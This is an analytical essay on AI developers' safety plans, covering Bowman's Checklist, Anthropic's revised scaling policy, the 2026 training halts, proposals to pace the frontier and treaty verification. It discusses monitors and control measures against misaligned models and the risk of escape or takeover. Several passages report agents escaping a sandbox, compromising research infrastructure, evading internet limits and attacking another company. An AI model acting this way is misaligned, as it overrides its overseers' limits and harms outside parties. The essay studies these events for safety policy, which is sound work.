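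The Checklist only groups the other twelve items by period. Eight belong to Chapter 1: writing well-judged company safety rules, working out what happens inside a model (interpretability), protecting algorithmic secrets, making society more resilient, forecasting dangerous capabilities, building adaptable research infrastructure, stress-testing safety cases, and clearly demonstrating emerging risks. The four in Chapter 2 are constant evaluation, careful deployment of dangerous systems, AI welfare, and tools that help people make high-stakes decisions.

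Bowman gives reasons for nearly all of these twelve, but most explain why the work is valuable rather than why it belongs in Chapter 1. Interpretability, for example, could supply some of the strongest evidence in a safety case, but he expects to need other evidence too. He is unsure whether algorithmic secrets will matter much in Chapter 1 and suggests protecting them "if only as practice". He lists adaptable infrastructure in Chapter 1 but says that much of the preparation for it may happen in Chapter 2.

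Bowman's best argument about order is that a developer should already have strong tests for the next safety level when its models reach the current one. If the tests come late, a company may discover that a model needed better security only after training it under weaker security, when somebody could already have stolen it. Good tests also need several rounds of correction, and the precautions they trigger take a long time to put in place.

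### Must a safety-minded developer stay at the frontier?

Bowman says that staying close to the frontier is perhaps the top priority in Chapter 1, subject to potentially very demanding safety constraints. He argues that a company would lose most of its opportunity to contribute if it ran short of compute, botched a major training run or missed an important new method. He also thinks that a company near the frontier can show its competitors that strict safety rules are practical.

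The research argument has some merit. Weak models cannot deceive their developers in the ways a strong model might, so experiments on weak models may not show how to catch a strong one deceiving them. Researchers who want to test a different way of training a frontier model also need the means to train one. But many other experiments only require access to a frontier model, which another developer can build.

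Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and saw data on training, compute and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). However, they were there by invitation, and METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Outside access is therefore a partial substitute for being a frontier developer, and it would be a better one if a law guaranteed it.

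Several readers of the Checklist objected that Bowman had left out race dynamics. If every company that cares about safety tries to stay near the frontier, the frontier moves faster. Succeeding at this item also leaves less time for the other eighteen in Chapter 1, because it brings TAI closer. Bowman's assumption that TAI will probably come this decade anyway partly answers the objection, but it works better for a company following others than for one in the lead.

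### What would make early TAI reliably harmless?

Bowman wants two layers of protection. The first is to train models to do what their developers intend. The main difficulty is that people have to supervise long, open-ended tasks that they can't check in full, and models may learn to score well without doing what was asked. He would accept some remaining misalignment in early TAI, because nobody would trust it with the highest-stakes decisions and people would probably catch a fault before it caused a global catastrophe.

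The second layer is a set of safeguards outside the model that should prevent serious harm even if the model is trying to cause it. Automated monitors would check what the model does, and people would check samples. Experts would also deliberately build small misaligned systems to test whether they could get past the safeguards. Bowman thinks this work may matter as much as alignment research in Chapter 1, partly because progress is easier to measure. Experts can count how often a hostile model gets past a monitor, but nobody can yet directly measure whether a model's goals are good.

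A monitor has to catch almost every dangerous action without blocking too much ordinary work. It also has to detect harm that a model spreads over many conversations, each of which looks innocent.

Anthropic was using monitoring of this kind at large scale by August 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before it took effect. It blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions in one month, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. These figures don't measure how much the monitors missed, which only tests with known attacks, like those Bowman describes, could estimate.

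Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doubted that a developer could make an intelligent system harmless and still use its intelligence. He thought that outside safeguards would fail once models became capable enough. Bowman could reply that they only need to work for early TAI, when people can still follow what models are doing. Ryan Greenblatt, who later co-wrote Plan A, agreed that developers should build such safeguards and thought they might be enough at the beginning of Chapter 2. He was less confident that they could keep the risk of takeover, escape or severe sabotage below about half a per cent for the whole chapter.

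The amount of protection needed also depends on how the company uses the model. Bowman concedes that a developer might manage with an AI research assistant that it uses only in-house under heavy expert monitoring. He dislikes this option because it would put the developer in a delicate position, and because broad release would benefit the public and keep the company in business. Those are reasons to sell TAI, but the prerequisite for AI systems to take over safety research is the standard for in-house use, which is easier to meet.

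Greenblatt's most important objection to the order is about security. Before early TAI, Bowman wants security that can stop all but the most sophisticated state attackers. He leaves protection against those attackers to Chapter 2. Greenblatt would require it as soon as AI makes AI researchers more than about five times as productive, which TAI could do from its first day if it fits Bowman's definition. Bowman is worried about the cost, since the stronger standard may mean cutting research computers off from outside networks and slowing everyone's work. Greenblatt's order seems better to me—

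better security can't bring back a model that somebody has already stolen.

### The missing middle step

Mowshowitz compared the Checklist to the gnomes' business plan in the television series *South Park*, which begins with collecting underpants and ends with profit, with only a question mark in between. He liked many of the items and thought that a company that achieved them would be far better off. But he saw no account of how AI systems would solve alignment during Chapter 2, or of why completing the list would be enough.

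One reader replied that early versions of the middle step already existed, since researchers had used language models to devise training methods and run interpretability experiments. Another answered that such demonstrations would not persuade the sceptics, who doubt that methods that work on weak systems will work on much stronger ones. Small demonstrations cannot settle the separate question of whether AI can help with alignment before anyone has aligned it.

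Bowman says that before Chapter 2 ends, the developer must have "fully, perfectly solved" the core challenges of alignment, or a related problem such as corrigibility, which means making an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. This has to come first for safety, because a misaligned superhuman system could quickly undermine every other protection. But Bowman doesn't say what evidence would show that the solution was perfect, so a developer couldn't use this requirement to decide when Chapter 2 is finished. Human-level AI systems would do much of the work, so people would also have to understand it well enough to judge the result.

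Bowman warns that Chapter 2 may end abruptly if AI-assisted research begins to accelerate itself, so the developer can't count on choosing when it ends. His prerequisite for Chapter 3 therefore holds only if someone can stop the next model from being built while alignment remains unsolved. This makes the Chapter 1 item on preparing to pause more important to the order than its place near the bottom of the list suggests.

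### Who makes the decisions in Chapter 3?

Chapter 3 of the Checklist has no items. Bowman hopes that by the stage it covers, the company will have made its most important decisions and governments will be heavily involved. If the company still has large decisions to make, he wants it to help hand them over to institutions that have "the democratic legitimacy, and the wisdom, to make them well". Some of those institutions may not exist yet.

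Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety and philosophy, objected that this leaves the hardest problems to an outside consensus without addressing whether anyone will be able to solve them. Even if developers can steer an AI perfectly, the people who steer it may be corrupt, easily persuaded or mistaken about what is good. He wanted developers to consider how they could help, for example by making AI systems more competent at philosophy.

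Bowman partly addresses this with his item on tools for high-stakes decisions. He suggests AI products that improve forecasting, education and consensus-building, and he wants them in use before Chapter 3. Better tools could help an existing institution make wiser decisions, but they would not give a new one legal authority or public trust, which take years to acquire. No item in the Checklist covers setting up the institutions that will make the final decisions. The closest is the Chapter 1 call for respected outside organisations to judge safety cases. Bowman says a company can do very little to create such organisations without a conflict of interest, though Greenblatt thought Anthropic could do more.

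Greenblatt also wanted an exit plan, meaning a description of the final state and an argument that it is acceptable. He feared that solving alignment and then handing over to governments would lead them to build wildly superhuman AI as fast as possible. He would stop at systems about as capable as top human experts, make them trustworthy enough for people to defer to their judgement, and then wait several years before going further. The American government and its allies would enforce the limit.

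Another reader doubted that the American government could organise a worldwide halt at that point, or would want to. The objection is serious, but Bowman's plan also relies on governments to act well in Chapter 3, and it gives them less time and no particular task. Greenblatt's version at least makes it clear that somebody must be able to enforce a halt before the first expert-level systems arrive.

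### The Magma plan

In January 2025, the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer published *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a plan for a fictional developer called Magma that wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Clymer gives rules for what Magma should put first at each stage, whereas Bowman lists goals and mostly leaves their relative importance open.

Until AI meaningfully speeds up AI research, Magma scales its models aggressively and spends most of its safety resources on preparation, mainly raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to have AI systems do safety research, and preparing extreme security. Magma changes these priorities when research accelerates, which is easier to observe than the arrival of an AI that can do every remote job.

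Clymer also describes several ways Magma could finish. It might develop trustworthy AI systems that make human safety researchers obsolete, or help bring about a long, coordinated slowdown. If neither is possible, it might give up its place as a frontier developer. Greenblatt had criticised Bowman for not planning seriously for that last case.

Both plans start with a company staying at the frontier, so the objection about racing applies to both. Clymer's plan has the advantage of specifying when the priority should change. Its weakness is that the company has to notice the trigger in time and accept the disadvantages of acting on it, after years of doing everything it could to keep up.

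### Which chapter were developers in by late 2026?

Bowman's chapters depend on what models can do, so measurements of AI's contribution to AI research are the best evidence of which chapter a developer has reached. The simplest measure is code. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Citing that account, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code as before 2025.

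Writing eight times as much code does not necessarily produce eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's total output. His estimate assumes that new code is as good and as concise as the old code, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers a wider range of work. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and had not reached AL5 in any area.

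Anthropic compiled the index from its own records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the company's caveats that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to evaluate AI work carries risks. The percentage also doesn't measure how important or difficult Claude's share of the work was.

OpenAI made a similar claim in September, when *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of their own. But high-level planning was a tiny fraction of the agents' work, and people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human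 four to eight hours.

All these figures measure work, and models do not necessarily improve as fast as the amount of work grows. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated in November that the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure is higher partly because METR counted models that Anthropic had not released. It is close enough to two that the company and METR may simply have described the same evidence differently. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private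 version of Anthropic's August risk report had a central estimate just below two.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. To account for these doubts, METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3.

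In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model reported much larger gains, saying on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, and even a true twelvefold gain on some tasks could leave the company only about twice as fast. If AI made half of all the work twelve times faster and left the other half unchanged, the overall speed-up would be 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.85, because the unchanged half would take up nearly all the time.

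Both companies were still in Chapter 1 under Bowman's definition of TAI, because no model could replace a person in every remote job. But Anthropic had probably entered Chapter 2 as Bowman describes its research, since AI was significantly speeding up progress without yet running the process alone. Greenblatt had noticed this ambiguity in 2024. He argued that an AI that could replace any AI researcher should speed up research more than tenfold, yet Bowman described a much milder acceleration in Chapter 2. The milder acceleration came first, so the work of Chapter 2 began before TAI.

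AI systems seem to have been doing mostly capabilities research when they began to take over safety research. In one week of July 2026, about 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety, as did about 12 per cent of the part used for AI-driven research. These figures may understate the work going into safety, because Anthropic considers them conservative and some safety research depends more on people than on compute.

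### What Chapter 1 had left unfinished

Bowman expected many Chapter 1 tasks to continue into Chapter 2. Making models reliably harmless is the clearest example. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down part of its training system before restoring it with tighter restrictions. The company also acknowledges that it does not know how to safely reach AI that improves itself without human help. So AI systems can do a great deal of research before their developers can reliably contain them, which means containment is necessary for the research to be safe but not for it to be possible.

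Tests for dangerous levels of research ability were also unfinished. Bowman wanted tests whose results would convince outsiders at once, ideally with unmistakable evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Even with access to private data, METR could not say for certain whether they had.

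Forecasts had also been too low. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Bowman wanted good forecasts so that companies could size their safety margins correctly. A company that had planned its security around those predictions would have had less time than it expected. The pace METR measured was still well below Greenblatt's fivefold threshold for the strongest security, although his figure refers to researchers' productivity and METR's to model improvement.

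The search for trusted outside judges had made some progress. Anthropic gave METR unusual access and let it reach its own conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He may well be right, but the redactions leave the public unable to check METR's reasoning. Bowman had also wanted companies to commit to accepting such a judge's decisions, but METR's assessment gave it no power to approve or stop a model.

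## Do AI developers wait for the earlier step before taking the next one?

Bowman's Checklist works only if a developer holds back its next model until the safeguards are ready. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the best-known attempt to make that wait a rule. Anthropic published it on 19 September 2023 with a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026, the company made that promise conditional on what its competitors do.

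### The original promise to pause

Anthropic (2026) describes the first RSP as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights. Each set of safeguards was an AI Safety Level (ASL), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. Anthropic (2023) aimed these rules at harm caused directly by a model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

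A gate is a rule in which the developer decides in advance what it must have in place before it goes on. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the company's commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of its policy. Anthropic would stop scaling up its models, delay releasing them, or both, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, interprets the first version of the policy in the same way. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

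OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three such policies and found that they set conditions for halting both development and deployment.

Anthropic kept to its planned order at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It activated that level's safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, although it wasn't sure its models had passed the threshold that required them. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic says it could do this alone and at reasonable cost, so the episode is weak evidence of what a developer does when waiting is expensive.

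The next level, ASL-4, went less well. When Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it promised to write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3, and warned that they might rely on methods nobody had yet invented. In February 2026, nine months after the ASL-3 safeguards came into use, the company still described its higher levels as "largely undefined", which left it without clear requirements to meet before moving on.

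### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Capability of the AI | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the weights become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
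| Helps expert-backed teams make new and far worse weapons | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument, but for well-resourced attackers |
| Has the access and skill to sabotage the organisations that rely on it | Report on capabilities, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that the AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
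| Automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security projects, full records of AI development, alignment assessments, outside review | Strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and dangerous goals in the AI itself |

The columns differ most in the last row. Anthropic lists work it will do, but in that column it doesn't say the next model must wait until the work succeeds. It adds that it can't guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe. It provisionally sets the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. METR's November estimate of a 1.9-times speedup in progress at Anthropic is close to that, although METR measured against a different period.

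Two kinds of document partly replace the requirement to finish one step before starting the next. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It grades itself on these goals but says they are not hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from the company's models and explains why the benefits justify it. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. These documents can embarrass a company that has fallen behind, but they don't stop it from training a model.

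Anthropic also retained its promise to follow the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In 2023, Anthropic committed to having safeguards ready before moving to the next model. In 2026, it made that commitment conditional on competitors accepting the same wait, or on Anthropic being far enough ahead of them. The original danger remains, since a thief can misuse a badly guarded model whether or not a competitor has a better one, but Anthropic changed its view of how much good its own pause would do.

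### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason is a collective action problem. Total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections determine how fast development goes, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

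A pause by a careful company is counterproductive only if the company's presence makes its competitors much safer. Suppose three developers each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If one stops and the other two don't change, the total falls from three points to two. For the total to rise instead, the other two would each have to become more than half a point riskier. Other companies did copy the RSP, and some built similar classifiers, which is some evidence of influence on competitors. But a company could keep publishing safety methods during a pause, at least for a while, and Anthropic gives no estimate of how much influence it would lose.

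Anthropic's second reason is that it turned out to be unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company had hoped that such a crossing would persuade governments and other companies to act. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

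Anthropic also found that governments had moved slowly and that Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the higher safeguards may be impossible for one company to build. The company cites a report in which the research organisation RAND says that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

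This last reason supports collective action, but it does not justify going ahead without it. If nobody can yet protect a model from the most capable states, the original rule would bar a developer from training a model that needs such protection. Anthropic could have kept the rule and waited. It decided, based on a judgement about competitors rather than security, that the drawbacks of waiting were too great while others carried on.

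### Was it ever a binding promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave a personal defence of the company's move away from "hard commitments" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move to upset people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

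A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* remembered it differently. He said that in almost every conversation he had on the subject, Anthropic employees contrasted the RSP with any vague promises about not advancing the state of the art, and told him it was an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he had found consistent. Another reader disputed this because Karnofsky had written a report in favour of if-then commitments.

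In an exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. He asked people to remember that he had called it empty, and a reader asked whether anyone could find where he had said so beforehand.

Karnofsky and the commenter can both be right, since a policy may contain an escape clause that the company's own staff don't emphasize when they describe it. The clause matters more than the description for the order of steps, because a company that can rewrite a requirement before it takes effect will do so when it has enough to lose by stopping. The people who relied on the requirement can then only complain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between April and July 2026. Some may have been improvements, but a competitor deciding whether to match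 the policy would have to keep up with the changes.

### What made developers stop in 2026

Both leading companies held back important steps in 2026. Most of these were halts, meaning the developer stopped because something had gone wrong, not because it had reached a gate.

| When | Developer | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Incidents during its own cybersecurity tests |
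| August | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks; its largest planned run until 28 August | An unreleased model escaped from its sandbox |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Agents got past limits on internet access and entered government websites |
| Late September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably keep within its authorised limits in internal tests |
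| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, until January at the earliest | No incident, according to the company |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the two-week pause on August 18. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A model trained this way often has tools, so it can do damage before anyone releases it. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment that is meant to keep a model away from the outside world.

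OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and stopped again within about four weeks. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that in one of the September incidents, an agent working on a search task in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Any conditions OpenAI had set for the August restart had not closed that gap.

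The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That is a condition for ending the pause, but only OpenAI can judge whether it is confident. At the start of December, Webtekno reported that it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of pre-release tests, not an escape. This case is closer to a gate, and it would be a true one if OpenAI had set the pass mark before running the tests.

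Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. It says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The delay therefore has a review date and a criterion for ending, but Anthropic chose both when it decided to stop, and it judges the result itself.

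These episodes count against the strongest form of the argument from competition, because they show that a leading developer can pause for some weeks without a deal. OpenAI says it stopped despite a serious competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic waited alone in November, although it had declined in February to commit to doing so. However, the delays were short, and the argument in version 3.0 is mainly about waits long enough to let a less careful company take the lead.

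### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce safety cases before frontier reinforcement-learning runs continue. OpenAI's own halts would then last until it had produced a safety case. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that AI developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop (including training) as well as to deploy.

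Applying the idea to training is harder, because the developer has to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet. Reinforcement learning makes this a little easier, since engineers can interrupt a run, examine the current model and argue only about the next part of the run. They could also base much of the case on the model's surroundings instead of the model itself, for instance by showing that an agent has no access to the internet. That kind of containment failed in OpenAI's incidents in August and September.

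A safety case for training therefore seems feasible for containment but much less feasible for alignment, because nobody has a trusted way to test a model's goals. A regulator who demanded a complete case for both would probably stop all frontier training. Some supporters may want that, but OpenAI presumably had a narrower requirement in mind.

### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued for this because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet. His plan, which uses the same slogan as the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, has three steps.

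1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

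Amodei writes that the steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order" and that some may be much harder than others. He mostly numbers them from what one company can do alone to what needs the most agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI followed.

He does argue that the first step helps the second. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that voluntary standards "will go better" if embedded evaluators can verify them. How much evaluators help depends on what companies promise. Companies could agree to delay releases without evaluators, because anyone can see whether a company has released a model, but only an insider can see whether engineers are using an unreleased model to build its successor.

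The firmest dependency is within the second step, where some agreements about pace have to wait for government action. Competing companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that Amodei wants governments to help with the discussions and allow limited exemptions. Common safety standards don't have to wait, and Amodei wants companies to work on them while legislators are still debating. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also interested in an agreement to slow down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that at a staff meeting he had raised the idea of a voluntary pause with competitors, but that agreement might be hard to reach.

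Amodei's plan doesn't require the third step to wait for the second. The United States announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents in September, when companies in democratic countries still had no common limit on pace. Amodei would also let the democracies slow down before China agrees to anything, because controls on chip exports should protect their lead. Plan A has the opposite political dependency, with a joint deal coming before the slowdown.

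In Amodei's view, capable models also had to come before a useful pause. He didn't want a pause in 2023 because he thinks researchers would have learned little from the extra time. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own for long, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Alignment research plausibly did need evidence from more capable models, but people could have used a pause in 2023 for work that didn't, such as designing inspections, training regulators or improving security.

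### What followed in November and December

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. One form of pacing he favours is a checkpoint, where the developer of a model that reaches a set level of capability needs evidence of particular safety properties before going further or deploying it. Anthropic adopted nearly the same rule for itself in 2023, but Amodei's would apply to every frontier company.

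The speed limit is a waiting period during which a developer can't use a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted 14 days as an experiment. He argued that even a short delay prevents a new model from immediately working on its successor, and said the company might lengthen its 14-day wait. The wait counts as a gate because the company sets it in advance, but it is a weak one because it ends on a fixed date regardless of what anyone has learned by then.

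The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends would total 360 to 540. These totals are upper limits on the time gained, because engineers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

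Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the offer of employee-like access was excellent but had not been fully met in practice, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Incomplete access also weakens the 14-day rule, since outsiders rely on the evaluators to learn whether Anthropic follows it.

Mowshowitz also wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei objects to a pause because authoritarian states might get ahead, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. A reliable deal with China would remove only the first objection. If the other two are enough for him to oppose a pause, he would oppose it even with a deal.

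Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards before their models cross each set capability threshold. They also want limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, though these limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grows. Their reason is that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it went far beyond what they could understand. For the first threshold, they would ask whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

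OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. Perplexity is easier to calculate than the danger of a biological weapon, so thresholds based on it might be less ambiguous than Anthropic's were. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code.

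Anthropic and OpenAI now both want a version of the rule Anthropic had in 2023, which required the earlier step to be finished before the next one, provided that it also applies to their competitors. Amodei would have governments enforce it, while Altman and Brockman left enforcement open. Until somebody enforces it, each company decides for itself how long to wait. If Anthropic extends its delay beyond January while a competitor overtakes it, that will be much better evidence that a developer is willing to wait than a six-week delay near the front of the field.

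## Does verification have to come before an international agreement on AI?

Anthropic and OpenAI want competitors bound by the same rules, and some of those competitors are Chinese. A rule that covered all of them would need an agreement between the United States and China. Each government would then want verification, meaning ways to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

Many people conclude that reliable checks must exist before anyone signs an agreement. Others reply that nobody will build the checks, or let foreign inspectors in to try them, until there is an agreement to enforce. These views can't both be entirely right, because rivals have signed arms treaties. Much of the disagreement comes from treating verification as one thing, when some checks need only a satellite, others need an inspector inside the building, and others need equipment that engineers have not finished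 designing.

### What states would have to check under MIRI's draft

The treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has fifteen articles and puts the United States and China in charge, as the first members of an Executive Council that decides unanimously. Other states would join later. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would adjust the treaty's limits and track chips, though either the United States or China could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the CTB's director could change an important limit alone, but MIRI says the change would need the Council's approval to last more than 30 days.

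The draft would monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. For a run between those thresholds, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run on site. The CTB could pause the run if its staff found something alarming. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, which is further training of an existing model.

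To enforce these limits, states would also have to control the chips. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored site. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second, so 16 of them would pass the monitoring threshold in about a week. Somebody with one small cluster could therefore evade monitoring quite easily, but would need about 10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 6 × 10^7 seconds, or two years, to reach the prohibited amount.

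Large sites are easy to find. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need at least 7 megawatts. MIRI says satellites can recognise sites of this size by their electrical substations and waste heat. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, which would not stand out. To find clusters that small, governments would depend on sales records, compulsory reporting, whistleblowers and police work, mostly in the country where the chips are. MIRI thinks smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so the manufacturers' records would not account for every chip.

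The draft also forbids some research into better algorithms, because such algorithms would weaken the compute limits. This is the hardest part to verify, since a researcher can work out a new algorithm without a large building or an unusual electricity supply. MIRI relies on the fact that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands, so governments could interview them. Inspectors would also check the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of forbidden research. A state could avoid this check by keeping its discoveries out of the monitored runs.

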